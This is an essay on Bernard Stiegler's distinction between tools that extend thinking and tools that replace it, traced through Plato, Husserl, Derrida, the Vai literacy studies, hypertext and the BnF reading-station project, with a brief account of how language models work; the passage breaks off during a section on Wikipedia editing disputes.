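# Tools that extend thinking and tools that replace it: Bernard Stiegler's distinction and large language models

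## Bernard Stiegler and the idea that thinking depends on tools

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher of technology. For about forty years he worked on one question: does a person gain or lose a power when a tool takes over part of their thinking? He answered that both happen, often through the same tool, and that people cannot avoid the problem by giving up tools, because human thinking has never existed without them. People now ask the same question about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write prose, computer code and mathematical proofs on request. Stiegler died more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so others have had to work out what his ideas imply about it.

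Stiegler came to philosophy late. He left school around May 1968, raised goats, and ran a jazz club where the philosopher Gérard Granel was a regular. Gerald Moore's obituary in Radical Philosophy, *Bernard Stiegler, 1952-2020*, recounts that when the police drove the club out of business, he turned to robbing banks and was caught at the fourth. He spent 1978 to 1983 in prisons in Toulouse and Muret, where he studied under Granel's supervision.

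In *Philosophising by Accident*, Stiegler describes his routine in prison. He began each day by reading the poet Mallarmé. He catalogued the texts he read, wrote commentaries on them, and turned the commentaries into writing of his own. In the evening he read novels, and he hardly spoke. Cut off from the world, he found that his inner life shrank to what he could remember of the world, and that he could rebuild it only through reading and writing. "The interior is nothing without the exterior," he concluded. Borrowing a comparison from Aristotle, he said that people do not notice the medium in which they think until they lose it, just as a fish does not notice water.

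One man's recollection of his cell, written down twenty years later, proves little about minds in general. The argument that Stiegler went on to build does not depend on it. It became a doctoral thesis under Jacques Derrida, the philosopher of writing and deconstruction, and in 1994 a book, *The Fault of Epimetheus*, the first volume of his series *Technics and Time*. ("Technics" is Stiegler's word for tools, machines and techniques taken together.)

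Stiegler also ran institutions. In 2005 he co-founded Ars Industrialis, an association that campaigned for a public policy on what its members called technologies of the mind and spirit. The following year he and Vincent Puig set up the Institut de recherche et d'innovation at the Centre Pompidou, the Paris arts centre. Programmers there built software for annotating films and texts, which Stiegler used in his own seminars. He spent much of his time getting such tools built, which is hard to reconcile with critics' occasional view that he was an enemy of machines.

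### A third kind of memory

Stiegler's argument starts from bones and stones, and draws mainly on the work of the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan. Stiegler sets out the steps in *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis*, an essay on the website of his association, Ars Industrialis.

Stiegler notes that biologists since August Weismann have recognised two memories in animals that reproduce sexually. The genome carries what the species has accumulated, and no individual can add its own experience to it. The nervous system stores what the individual learns, which is lost when the animal dies. Early humans and their ancestors acquired a third memory. Stiegler's example is a skeleton about 1.75 million years old, found with its tools in 1959 in the Olduvai ravine in East Africa. Walking upright had freed the creature's hands, and its means of attack and defence, which other animals carry as teeth and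 claws, had moved outside the body. Leroi-Gourhan calls this exteriorization. Stiegler uses the term more widely, to mean putting a memory, a skill or a mental operation into an object such as a text or a machine.

A worked flint is made for cutting meat, but its shape also records the gestures that formed it. Someone who never met the maker can pick it up, see how the edge works and make another. What one individual learned can outlive that individual without being passed on through the genes. Leroi-Gourhan also observed that the cortex practically stopped evolving with the Neanderthals, while tools went on changing enormously. From that point, technical change no longer depended on biological change.

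Stiegler overstates his case when he writes that the flint made it possible, for the first time in the history of life, to pass on individually acquired knowledge non-biologically. Songbirds and chimpanzees also pass on learned behaviour, by imitation. But his argument needs only the narrower claim that tools can preserve knowledge without the living model that imitation requires in every generation. Someone who digs up a flint after a thousand years can still learn something from it.

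He draws a stronger conclusion from it, that people do not first have finished thoughts and then copy them into objects. On Stiegler's account, a writer organises a thought by writing it down, because only then can she go back over it and see what is wrong with it. Harry Halpin, a computer scientist who did postdoctoral work under him, describes a spiral of exteriorization and interiorization, in which people put thoughts into outside objects and take them back in by learning and practice. *The Philosophical and Technical Legacy of Bernard Stiegler* (Halpin, 2021) compares this with the "extended mind" of the philosopher Andy Clark, Halpin's doctoral supervisor, for whom devices outside the head can be part of a person's mind. Clark and Stiegler reach that conclusion from opposite philosophical traditions, but Stiegler adds that the tool reshapes the thoughts of the person who uses it.

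Daniel Ross, Stiegler's translator, gives the most radical version in *A Summary of Bernard Stiegler* (2020), where he writes that technics "is not in time but rather constitutes time as such". In plainer terms, people have a past older than their own lives, and so a history, because that past reaches them through objects.

### A melody heard, remembered and recorded

To explain how an external object can become part of someone's perception, Stiegler turned to Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience from the first-person point of view), and to Husserl's favourite example, a melody.

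Only one note of a melody sounds at a time, but a listener hears a tune because the notes that have just passed are still present in her hearing of the current one. Husserl called this primary retention. When she recalls the tune the next day, she draws on secondary retention, which is memory in the everyday sense. Stiegler added a third kind, tertiary retention, which is memory held in a technical object, such as a groove in wax or a file on a phone.

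*Organology of Dreams and Archi-Cinema* (Stiegler, 2014) describes how the three affect one another. Nobody retains everything in a passage of music. What a listener notices depends on her memories and the expectations they give her, so two people at the same concert hear it differently. If she plays the same record twice, the second hearing differs from the first, even though the recording is unchanged, because her memory of the first guides what she notices. Before the phonograph, she could not have been sure that memory caused the difference, since the musicians might have played differently. Stiegler dates this new way of listening to 1877, the year the phonograph was invented. He is also certain that it contributed to Schönberg's music, but he does not argue for this claim.

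When two people play the same record repeatedly, one may get a little less from the piece each time until she stops hearing it, while the other finds more in it with every playing.

In his 2016 lectures in Nanjing, Stiegler summarized the relation in a formula, A = R3 (R/P). A is attention, R is retentions, and P is protentions, Husserl's word for expectations. R3 is tertiary retention, through which retentions and protentions combine. The formula is shorthand for the claim that the records a society keeps affect how its members pay attention, and that thinking is a form of attention. However, Stiegler (2020) argues in *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019* that technical objects condition thinking without determining it, and that each opens possibilities ranging from the worst to the best.

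### Remedy, poison and the loss of knowledge

Stiegler called an object with such a range a *pharmakon*, ancient Greek for both remedy and poison. Plato had applied the word to writing, and Derrida had made it famous again; Stiegler extended it to every technique. Ars Industrialis' *Vocabulary*, a glossary of the group's terms, gives the internet as an example, because it lets its users take part and also collects data about them for marketing. Stiegler believed that the poison never goes away and that people can only keep fighting it, whereas Marx and Engels, as he read them, thought that society could overcome the harm that machines do to workers. The members of Ars Industrialis still allow that a society may prohibit a technique whose poison it cannot contain, and they give nuclear power as an example.

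Grammatization is the breaking of a continuous flow, such as speech or gesture, into separate elements that people or machines can record and reproduce. The French philosopher Sylvain Auroux used the term for the alphabet, which turns speech into fewer than thirty signs. Stiegler applied it to the machine tool, which breaks down a worker's movements in the same way, and then to computers, which break down the work of analysis. One of his examples was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading professional player of the board game go in 2016.

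Stiegler uses "proletarianization" to mean the loss of knowledge that occurs when what people know passes into a machine or system that they only serve or consume. He took the idea from Marx's factory worker but did not tie it to poverty or ownership, so a well-paid banker can also be a proletarian. He saw the loss spread in three stages, from the skills of making things to the arts of living and then to theoretical knowledge. People who no longer remember phone numbers because their phones store them experience this loss on a small scale.

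But the phone had been storing those numbers for years, and writing has stored far more for millennia without leaving its users ignorant, so storage alone cannot be the problem. Moore's definition in the Radical Philosophy obituary adds the condition that users take in no corresponding knowledge in return when their know-how and life skills pass into machines.

### Extending and replacing

On Stiegler's account, what matters is whether people take back in what they have put outside. He never sorted tools into those that extend thinking and those that replace it, though readers often summarize this body of work that way. His own principles rule out such a division, because if every technique is a *pharmakon*, no tool only extends thinking.

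The closest match to the readers' contrast is in a footnote to the glossary, where the members of Ars Industrialis commit to working on memory aids that promote recollection "but do not replace" it. They say that a recording by itself is dead memory, and that somebody still has to do the remembering. Another footnote comes closer to giving a criterion: "Exteriorization only makes sense if it is interiorized."

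Satellite navigation, one of Stiegler's own examples, illustrates the difference. A driver who follows the spoken directions for a year and then cannot cross town without them has transferred a skill to the device and learned nothing from it. Her neighbour uses the same device to learn the town. He looks over the route before setting out, and after a few trips he leaves the device switched off. Stiegler described only the first driver, and expected automatic steering to eventually make even her unnecessary.

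Whether a tool extends thinking or replaces it depends on both how people use it and how it is built. Halpin comes close to attributing the difference to use alone when he locates it in how people use technics in their daily lives and struggles. Stiegler's account of the mass media shows why the object matters too. In his essay for Ars Industrialis, he argues that a person who learns to read acquires the means to write, but a person can watch television for a lifetime without being able to make a programme, because machines do both the coding and the decoding. The obituary in Radical Philosophy gives a similar example, a smartphone whose owner cannot take off the back and find another use for what is inside. A determined user can learn from almost any object, but some objects require that learning, while others are built so that nobody needs it.

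A harder problem is how much of what people delegate to a tool they must interiorize. Hardly anyone who uses a calculator for square roots relearns the method on paper, and they are not obviously worse off. If interiorization meant relearning every delegated operation, no tool would save people any work. The criterion is usable only if some of what people delegate matters more than the rest, and much of the disagreement about language models is over what matters more.

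### How a language model produces text

An LLM writes in small pieces, mostly words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary. After "she hummed the", for example, "tune" gets a high probability and "gravel" a very low one. The program picks a piece, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths can be adjusted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set those strengths in stages. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes, which for text means giving too little probability to the piece that actually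 came next. In later training, developers reward outputs that human judges prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, correct outputs. They have also trained recent models to write out intermediate steps before answering. An AI agent is a model of this kind with added software that gives it a memory, a web browser or the use of a computer, so that it can plan and pursue a goal with little supervision. Someone who sets an agent a goal therefore hands over many decisions about what to do next, and not only the wording, as when asking a chatbot for a paragraph.

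## Writing as the first case: Plato, Husserl and Derrida

Around 370 BC, Plato wrote a story in which an Egyptian king objects to writing. In his essay for Ars Industrialis, Stiegler calls the story the first account of proletarianization, more than two thousand years before Marx described the factory. Writing is the easiest case to study because people have lived with it long enough to see some of what it does.

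### The king's objection

The story comes near the end of the *Phaedrus*. The god Theuth shows King Thamus his inventions, which include arithmetic, astronomy and dice. He is proudest of letters, which he calls "an elixir of memory and wisdom" in Harold Fowler's translation (Perseus Digital Library). Thamus replies that inventors are too fond of their inventions to judge them. He predicts that people who learn to write will stop practising their memory because they will trust marks outside themselves. They will also read a great deal without instruction and seem to know things they do not.

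Either of Thamus's predictions could come true without the other. A lawyer may forget most of the cases she has read, since they are on her shelf, and still reason well from any of them. A student may know a textbook by heart and understand none of it, which fulfils only the second prediction. In *Making a Mouk*, a seminar talk on online courses, Stiegler (2016) was more worried about this kind of student, who can repeat a text "like a parrot". Thamus blames reading without instruction, so his second objection is as much an argument for teachers as against books.

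Socrates, who tells the story, adds his own complaint that written words seem intelligent, but anyone who questions them gets the same words back. They also reach people who have no interest in them, and they need their author to defend them. He concludes that writing is useful only for reminding people of what they already know, though he accepts that a wise man may write reminders for his own forgetful old age and for others on the same path.

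The complaint that writing cannot answer questions does not apply to a chatbot, which can. Thamus's objections apply more easily. Alombert, in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, sees in them the dangers of today's language models, while those who disagree point out that the alarm is very old and that writing survived it.

### Doubling a square in the sand

Plato called real knowledge *anamnesis*, or recollection, and contrasted it with *hypomnesis*, the external reminder. In the *Meno* (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates claims that the soul is immortal and already knows everything, so learning is only remembering. To prove this, he calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry.

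Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet, and the boy works out that its area is 2 × 2 = 4 square feet. Socrates then asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area, 8 square feet, would be. The boy says twice as long, 4 feet. But 4 × 4 = 16, and the drawing shows four copies of the first square inside the new one. The answer must lie between 2 and 4, so the boy tries 3, but 3 × 3 = 9. Socrates tells him that if he would rather not calculate, he can point to the line. The boy says he does not know.

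Socrates now puts four of the original squares together into one large square, 4 feet by 4. He draws a diagonal across each small square, so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square of area 4 into two halves of area 2. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8. The line the boy was looking for is the diagonal of the original square.

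Socrates concludes that the boy recovered the knowledge from within himself. Stiegler considers the drawing in the sand indispensable and calls it a "crutch of understanding". He writes that the boy's thoughts keep passing away and his attention wanders to new objects. The drawing keeps the result of each step in view while the boy takes the next one. This means that the recollection Plato prized depended on the kind of external support he distrusted.

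Stiegler has the boy tracing the figure and treats the gesture as significant, but in Plato, Socrates draws it. (The sand comes from a translator's note.) In Benjamin Jowett's version, on the McGill University page *Plato’s Meno*, Socrates mentions a square "which I have drawn". The boy worked with somebody else's figure, as most people do when they learn geometry, rather than putting his own thoughts outside himself. He still needed the figure, but his share in the reasoning looks smaller. Socrates also introduced the diagonal, and when he first asked how large the tilted square was, the boy said that he did not understand.

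The mathematics gives a stronger reason for the drawing than Stiegler does. The diagonal is 2√2 feet long, about 2.83, and no whole number or fraction equals it exactly, so the boy could never have found its length by guessing such numbers. With the figure in front of him, he could point to the line without having a number for it.

Plato thought the boy still had more to learn. Socrates says that the new opinions have only been stirred up "like a dream", and that the boy will understand them as exactly as anyone if people ask him the same questions repeatedly and in different forms. So a pupil can reach the right answer with a teacher and a diagram and still have most of the learning to do. Plato's view here comes very close to Stiegler's demand for interiorization.

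### Derrida on memory and its supports

Fowler's "elixir" translates the Greek word *pharmakon*. In *Dissemination*, Derrida objects to translating it as "remedy", because that hides the word's other meaning, "poison". The king's reply, that Theuth has passed off a poison as a cure, depends on both meanings. Derrida did not think Plato, who himself wrote dialogues, was simply an enemy of writing. He remarked that only "a blind or grossly insensitive reading" could take him for one, a sentence Tampoia quotes at the start of *Bi-medial Plato, Derrida's pharmakon*.

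Derrida targets the contrast between a living memory, which brings a truth back to mind, and a dead one, which only repeats marks. He begins from a point Plato accepts, that living memory has limits. A memory without limits would have everything present to it at once, and so nothing to recall. A limited memory has to recall what is absent through something present that stands for it, such as a name or an image. Anything that stands for something absent in this way is a sign, and writing is made of signs. People therefore rely on signs even when they remember without writing. In Derrida's words, "The outside is already within the work of memory."

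Derrida also accuses Plato of reasoning like the man in Freud's joke who returns a borrowed kettle with holes in it. The man says that the kettle is brand new, that the holes were there when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed a kettle. In Derrida's reading, Plato claims that writing lies outside memory and leaves it undamaged, that writing damages memory from within, and that memory already had holes in it.

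The charge of contradiction is unfair to Thamus. Writing can be external to memory and still weaken it, just as a plaster cast stays outside the leg but wastes the muscle. Derrida's argument from limited memory is better, though much of Plato's contrast still holds. Remembered words may be signs too, but unlike written words, they fade without practice and a stranger cannot read them.

Stiegler mainly adds a history. Derrida's argument applies to any sign in any period, so it gives no reason to prefer a notebook to a television. Stiegler wanted to know what each new support, from the alphabet to the computer, made easier or harder for the people who used it. He also agreed with more of the king's complaint than Derrida did, because he thought that people who hand their memory to devices lose knowledge. If nobody can think without supports, the practical dispute is about which ones a society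 builds and who controls them, which is why Stiegler called memory a political question.

### Husserl's worry about science

Husserl came to the subject of writing through mathematics. He wanted to know how a truth that one person sees at one moment becomes permanently available to everyone. He took up the problem in "The Origin of Geometry", a 1936 manuscript that Derrida translated into French. The English edition of Derrida's *Introduction to the Origin of Geometry* includes Husserl's essay as an appendix.

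Suppose someone sees, for the first time in history, why the square on a square's diagonal has twice the area of the original. Her insight fades within moments, but she can go through the steps again and recognize the same truth. If she explains it to a neighbour who follows every step, the two share one truth rather than merely having similar experiences. That truth still depends on them, and it is lost if both die. Writing ends this dependence by reaching people the writer never addresses, which is why Husserl calls it communication "become virtual".

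Once the proof is written down, its meaning is what Husserl calls "sedimented", like a layer that has settled. A reader can accept the sentence passively, as people do when they skim a newspaper. Or she can work through it until she sees for herself why it is true, which Husserl calls reactivation. He thought geometry requires some passive acceptance, because each result rests on earlier ones and a geometer returning from a break cannot first work through the whole chain down to the original premises. If she had to, Husserl says, she would have no energy left for anything new, and a science like modern geometry would be impossible.

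Science grows because people build on results whose grounds they are not thinking about. Husserl argues that this is safe as long as the starting points can be made evident again, because logic then guarantees that everything deduced from them can be made evident too, however long the chain. He admits that this is an idealization, since no person or society could actually relive centuries of deduction. But geometers must still be able to return to the starting points, which includes knowing how the basic concepts arose from practical work such as measuring land. If they hand down the theorems without this ability, geometry becomes "a tradition empty of meaning". Husserl believed that this had already happened and was the situation "of the whole modern age".

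Husserl partly blamed the schools. Pupils learn to handle ready-made concepts by strict rules, he writes, and the figures in their textbooks take the place of the original insight. The boy in the *Meno* needed a figure to understand the problem, so a drawing can evidently support insight as well as replace it. Algebra makes the replacement even easier. A pupil who writes x² = 8 and presses the square-root key gets 2.83, but may never find out that this is the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of 2. In a passage that Derrida cites from *The Crisis of European Sciences*, his last major work, Husserl says that turning geometry into arithmetic almost automatically empties it of its sense. He makes the same charge against physics in that book. *Implications between teleological advancement and the return to origins* summarizes his argument that scientists dress the world of the senses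 in a "garb of ideas", made of numbers and algebra, as if nature were mathematics in itself.

Husserl says that sciences can develop vigorously for centuries without the ability he describes, and he does not claim that their theorems are false. This makes his complaint hard to assess, because no amount of success counts against it. A sceptic may reply that a loss doesn't matter if it never produces a wrong answer. Husserl answers that people who cannot go back to the grounds of their science have no way of knowing whether it has a genuine meaning. A more practical answer is that formulas sometimes fail in new cases, and then somebody has to know where they came from.

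Husserl's standard helps with the calculator problem, the question of how much people must take back of what they delegate. They must be able to recover the reasons for each operation when it matters, but they need not repeat it. Husserl doesn't settle who must be able to do this. He writes as if every geometer should be able to trace every theorem to its source, which was already hopeless in 1936. If it is enough that somebody can, the standard is much easier to meet, at least until AI produces proofs that nobody has followed.

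### Readers who can write, and books with indexes

Reactivating a written proof takes a reader who can do what the writer did. Stiegler thought that the alphabet had a special advantage here. Its reader has spent years turning herself into what he calls an instrument of reading, and she would use the same signs to write, so he describes her as potentially a writer, though not necessarily an author. He gives the idea a political side as well. Greek citizens could read the laws they lived under, and could therefore criticize them. (Meno's slave, of course, was not a citizen.)

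The word "potentially" is needed in that claim because many people have learned to read scripture without learning to compose anything in its language. The alphabet makes it possible for readers to reply in writing, but somebody still has to teach them how. Stiegler's contrast with television still holds, since no amount of schooling would have let viewers reply through the set.

Printing again changed how people read. From the late fifteenth century, books accumulated so quickly that readers needed help finding their way around them, and Stiegler lists the aids they devised: page numbers, tables of contents, indexes, glossaries, bibliographies and library catalogues. He thinks these aids began to guide reading, a role that electronic systems later took over. Before, scholars had to remember where things were. An index spares them some of that remembering and lets them compare what twenty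 authors wrote about the diagonal of a square. It also lets a reader in a hurry turn straight to the theorem and skip the proof.

### Does writing change how people think?

Stiegler held that a tool reshapes the thoughts of its users, and the anthropologist Jack Goody had already made a similar case about writing. Goody and Watt (1963) argued in *The Consequences of Literacy* that alphabetic writing helped to separate history from myth and to produce formal logic. The psychologist David Olson later called this family of views the literacy hypothesis, and in *Language Literacy Mind* he describes it as a "bold claim". In an extract on the P2P Foundation page *Jack Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody explains that writing makes speech visible and fixed, so people can examine it. A listener who hears two versions of a story a year apart may not notice that they conflict,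 but the conflict is hard to miss when both are written side by side. Goody also thought that writing freed the mind from having to store everything, which is much the same change that Thamus described, though Goody welcomed it.

The evidence did not separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling, because nearly everywhere, people who learn to read also go to school, where they learn much else. Patricia Greenfield, for example, had found that Wolof children in Senegal who attended school were better at sorting objects by different features and explaining their choices than those who did not. She attributed this partly to written language, though she had not tested literacy on its own.

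Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied literacy apart from schooling among the Vai of Liberia, who had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier, with a sign for each syllable. In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) report that between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write the script. They learned it without schools or professional teachers, usually from a friend or relative. Other Vai read Arabic, mostly for the Qur'an, and a small group had learned English at school. The fieldwork lasted from 1973 to 1978, according to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, Spinuzzi's (2018) review of Scribner and Cole's 1981 book.

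They began by giving more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those earlier researchers had relied on. People with more years of school did better, but people who could read and write Vai and had not been to school did no better than people who could not read at all.

Scribner and Cole then tested a narrower idea, that literacy makes people more aware of language itself. They asked people to define words, reason from the premises of a syllogism, tell an object from its name and explain what was wrong with ungrammatical sentences. People literate in Vai did slightly better on some of these tasks, notably the grammar task. But doing well on one task hardly predicted doing well on another, so the researchers were not measuring a single, general awareness of language.

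After a year of this, the researchers started instead from what the Vai did with their script. The Vai kept business accounts, recorded gifts at funerals and, above all, wrote letters, which taxi drivers carried between villages. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history of the research laboratory to which Cole belonged, describes the experiments that followed. In one, people learned a simple board game and then dictated a letter explaining it to somebody in another village. Those who could write Vai did far better than those who could not, and the more experience people had of reading and writing, the more they did to set the scene for a distant reader. In another, people combined pictures into new words by their sounds. For example, a chicken (*ti-ye*) and a paddle (*laa*) make the word for "waterside". People who could not read managed this about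 half the time, while those who knew the script were highly proficient, especially when the sounds had to change as the words joined. Across all the experiments, the closer a task came to something people did with the script, the clearer the effect of knowing it.

The Vai who learned the script chose to do so out of personal interest. They may already have been better at explaining things, which could partly account for the board-game result. Self-selection also makes the lack of a general effect more convincing, because people who chose to learn should have had an advantage from the start.

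The literacy hypothesis did badly for individuals, since learning to write does not by itself teach an adult to think abstractly. Goody's claim about whole societies is a separate question, and Scribner and Cole warn against confusing the effects of literacy over history with its effects on a person today. The Vai used their script mainly for letters and records. They had no tradition of writing for a wide public, so they accumulated few of the arguments and objections that Goody thought writing allowed a society to build up. A study of living adults could not show what several centuries of such accumulation would do.

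Stiegler's claim that tools reshape thinking still holds in a modest form, since people get better at what they practise with the tool. He himself cited stronger evidence, Maryanne Wolf's account of brain imaging, for the view that learning to read reorganizes the brain. That is compatible with the Liberian results, since learning to read can change the brain without improving logic. In *Making a Mouk*, Stiegler also gave schools and universities the job of turning a poisonous *pharmakon* into a curative one, and the schooled Vai did better on the general tests. But those tests looked a lot like schoolwork. LCHC records that Cole and his colleagues had already begun to suspect, from earlier work in Mexico, that schooling too mainly teaches people to do the kinds of things they do in school.

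## What Stiegler saw in hypertext and the early web

A Vai man who sent a letter by taxi could expect a reply the same way, but someone reading a printed book can't reply through it, and any notes she writes in the margin stay in her own copy. The inventors of hypertext, text on a screen with links to other texts, wanted readers to be able to add to what they read. Stiegler was designing tools for this before most people had heard of the web, and much of what he later hoped computers would do goes back to that work.

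### From the memex to the web

In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush published "As We May Think", an article about an imaginary desk he called the memex. Its owner would keep his books, letters and notes in it on microfilm and read them on screens. He could also link any two documents, so that one would call up the other, and build a trail of these links. In Bush's example, a man who wants to know why the short Turkish bow did better than the English longbow in the Crusades goes through encyclopedias and histories, links the useful passages and adds a page of his own. Years later he copies the whole trail for a friend, who puts it into his own memex.

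Douglas Engelbart, who had read Bush, set out a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He used "augmenting" to mean improving people's ability to handle complex problems, and he thought that tools, language, methods and training had to improve together. He showed how much depends on the tool by tying a pencil to a brick and writing with it, which was slow and clumsy. He then asked, as Stiegler could have, how books and science would have developed if pencils had always been that hard to use.

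Ted Nelson coined the word "hypertext" in 1965. He wanted links that ran in both directions, quotations that stayed connected to their source, and a record of every earlier version of a text. These features are more useful together. A link lets a reader connect a passage to another that contradicts it, and an annotation lets her explain the contradiction where the next reader will find it. If the system also keeps old versions, strangers can safely edit the text, because anyone can undo the damage.

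The web that Tim Berners-Lee proposed in 1989 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, was simpler. Its links run one way. Anyone can link to a page without asking its author, which helped the web spread, but readers of that page cannot see who has linked to it or what they said. Berners-Lee's first browser could also edit pages. The browsers that made the web popular a few years later left out editing, so most people first knew the web as something to read.

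*The Shadow of the Machine*, a 2025 paper by the hypertext researcher Millard, traces the whole hypertext tradition to Engelbart's idea of amplifying the intellect. Millard also admits a limit that the tradition's admirers tended to overlook. Readers of early hypertexts chose their own path, but somebody else had laid out the paths and planned what they would discover, so readers had much less freedom than if they had been adding links themselves.

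### Reading stations for a national library

Stiegler came to these questions in the mid-1980s, through a research programme on new technologies at the Collège international de philosophie in Paris. *Technologies of Memory and Imagination* (Stiegler, 2018), a translation of an essay he published in 1986, argues that alphabetic writing was the first "new technology". He thinks France taught its whole population to read and write in the nineteenth century mainly because industry needed literate workers. But literacy could not be limited to what was useful to industry, and it also made workers better able to criticize. He wanted something similar for computers and video, and feared that society would otherwise divide into active and inactive people.

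Stiegler also worried in the essay that the new media made it easier to program what people remember and to leave them nothing to interpret. He mentioned the automatic generation of literary texts as a reason to rethink what an author is. In a shorter piece from 1985, *Technology and Media* (Stiegler, 2025), he had written that intelligence "has always already been artificial", because it has always depended on technical supports. He was both hopeful and worried from the start, though the balance between the two shifted.

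In July 1988 President Mitterrand announced a vast new national library, and a report that November proposed equipping it with stations for computer-assisted reading. Stiegler, who taught at the technical university in Compiègne, chaired the working group on the stations from September 1989. In 1990 he was also among nine scholars, including historians, linguists and mathematicians, who tried out existing software and reported on what they needed. The planners wanted 250 to 300 stations in private booths, where readers could work on digitized books, add documents of their own and take their notes home. *Du Poste de Lecture Assistée par Ordinateur (P.L.A.O.) au schéma numérique* (Dumas Primbault, 2025) traces the project through the library's archives.

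In his 1991 article *Annotation, Navigation, Electronic Editions*, Stiegler explains what such a station was for. He compares the scholar to Hop-o'-My-Thumb, the fairy-tale boy who marks his way through the forest. Birds eat the boy's breadcrumbs, and he gets home only when he uses white stones. Underlinings, slips of paper and folders are like the breadcrumbs, because the reader forgets where she left them. A computer could make them more like the stones, so that she could find them again.

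In a prototype at Compiègne, a reader showed how important a passage was by changing the colour of its letters. She could then describe its content by adding keywords and notes or by linking it to a translation, a commentary or another passage. The program recorded every mark, so she could search her own annotations as well as the author's text. A historian might ask for every passage she had marked as very important and tagged "memory", and get a summary of the book as she had read it. Stiegler imagined that the reader would have her own table of contents alongside the author's.

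Like a printed index, the program leaves the reader less to remember, but she still decides what is important and which texts belong together. Without those decisions, the machine has nothing to search. Stiegler wrote that the machine does not replace the reader's talent for bringing things together but lets her exercise it more rigorously. This is about as close as he came to describing a tool that extends thinking, and using it is rather demanding. He knew that people who make hypertexts often create so many links that they get lost. His remedy was to label each link by type, such as translation or commentary, and to agree on common formats so that scholars could exchange annotations.

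The library never installed the stations. Stiegler later said the work stopped in 1993, when Édouard Balladur became prime minister. Dumas Primbault dates the end to 1994 and 1995, which seems more accurate, since *Digitisation of the new Bibliothèque Nationale de France* (1994) still promised readers 300 of them. He also gives reasons besides politics: the new library merged with the old one, money was short, and the internet made it odd to build tools that people could use only inside the building. A new head of the project declared that the library was not a research laboratory.

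There were also practical difficulties. According to *La lecture assistée par ordinateur*, an account of the plans, the library expected to open with about 100,000 books stored as page images. A computer cannot search the words in an image until other software has recognized them, and Stiegler's article deals only with books stored as text.

The library instead built Gallica, a website that opened in 1997. Dumas Primbault reports that the programmer behind it had never read the nine scholars' reports. Gallica now offers more than ten million documents to anyone with an internet connection, and people visit it almost 20 million times a year, mostly to read or download. The historian Gaëlle Béquet, whose work Dumas Primbault draws on, criticizes the earlier plan for serving professional scholars and neglecting librarians and the general public. She has a point, because nearly everyone can read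 Gallica, whereas the three hundred planned stations would have served only a few people, even if those few could have contributed a great deal.

Dumas Primbault also found that Gallica's users mostly stayed within the old subject divisions of library catalogues as they moved through the collection, even though they told him they didn't care about those divisions. This is awkward for the theory of hypertext, because the stations' planners had hoped that links would free readers from such divisions.

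### From a turbine to a conversation

By the mid-2000s, Stiegler had a general account of how a medium like the reading station differs from one like television. He took its central term, "associated milieu", from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher who studied how machines develop. In his essay for Ars Industrialis, Stiegler explains the term with Simondon's example of the Guimbal turbine, which generates electricity in tidal power plants.

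The Guimbal turbine and its generator sit inside the pipe that carries the water. A generator small enough to fit there would overheat in air, but the water that drives it also cools it. Stiegler says that the water's pressure also seals the machine, whereas in Simondon's own account oil inside the casing does this, because its pressure is higher than that of the water outside. Simondon uses the term "associated milieu" for surroundings that the engineer has made part of how the machine works, as the water is here.

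Stiegler then moves from water to language. A listener belongs to a conversation because she can answer, and can say something that nobody else would have said. Her answer may also change the language a little, if other people pick up her expressions or the way she uses a word. Stiegler calls this transindividuation, the process by which people form shared meanings, here a language, while being formed by them. He overstates the point when he says that people can hear a language only if they can speak it, since many children of immigrants understand their parents' language well but cannot hold a conversation in it. But if everybody understood a language and nobody spoke it, it would stop changing and would soon have no new listeners.

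Broadcasting produces what Stiegler calls a dissociated milieu, in which some people make and others consume. This is due as much to cost as to the equipment. Television pictures cost so much that a company can recover the money only by showing them to millions, so a few producers supply everyone else. In *The Proletarianization of Sensibility*, Stiegler (2017) cites earlier versions of this complaint. In 1937 the composer Béla Bartók said that people should listen to music on the radio only if they followed the score. In the eighteenth century the Count de Caylus held that nobody could talk about a painting without having copied it.

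Bartók's standard would rule out radio for almost everyone. It also fits poorly with Stiegler's own account of the phonograph, in which a listener can find more in a record with each hearing without playing an instrument. Stiegler's better examples concern access to equipment. Nothing about film itself had kept audiences from making it, and in *Making a Mouk* he points out that the French New Wave, the film movement of around 1960, owed much to the 16mm camera and the portable Nagra tape recorder, which let amateurs make films outside the studios.

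He thought the internet did this for everyone. In the essay for Ars Industrialis he calls it an associated milieu in which "the receivers are placed in a position of being senders", and he cites free software, whose users can read and rewrite the programs they run. He believed digital networks could end the division between producers and consumers that broadcasting had imposed, but only if a new industrial model, backed by public policies, put these technologies at the service of the people using them.

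### How Wikipedia settled on a name for a city

Wikipedia, which its readers can edit, comes closer to Stiegler's description than almost anything else on the web. One of its editors' long disputes was over what to call Gdańsk, a Polish city that for centuries had a mostly German-speaking population and the German name Danzig.

Suppose the Wikipedia article on Arthur Schopenhauer says he was born in Danzig in 1788. An editor changes the name to Gdańsk because the city then belonged to the Polish crown. The new version appears immediately, but Wikipedia keeps the old one in the article's history, where anyone can compare the two. A second editor, who cares more about what the inhabitants called their city, restores the first version with a click. In the early 2000s, editors repeatedly undid each other's work in this way across many articles.

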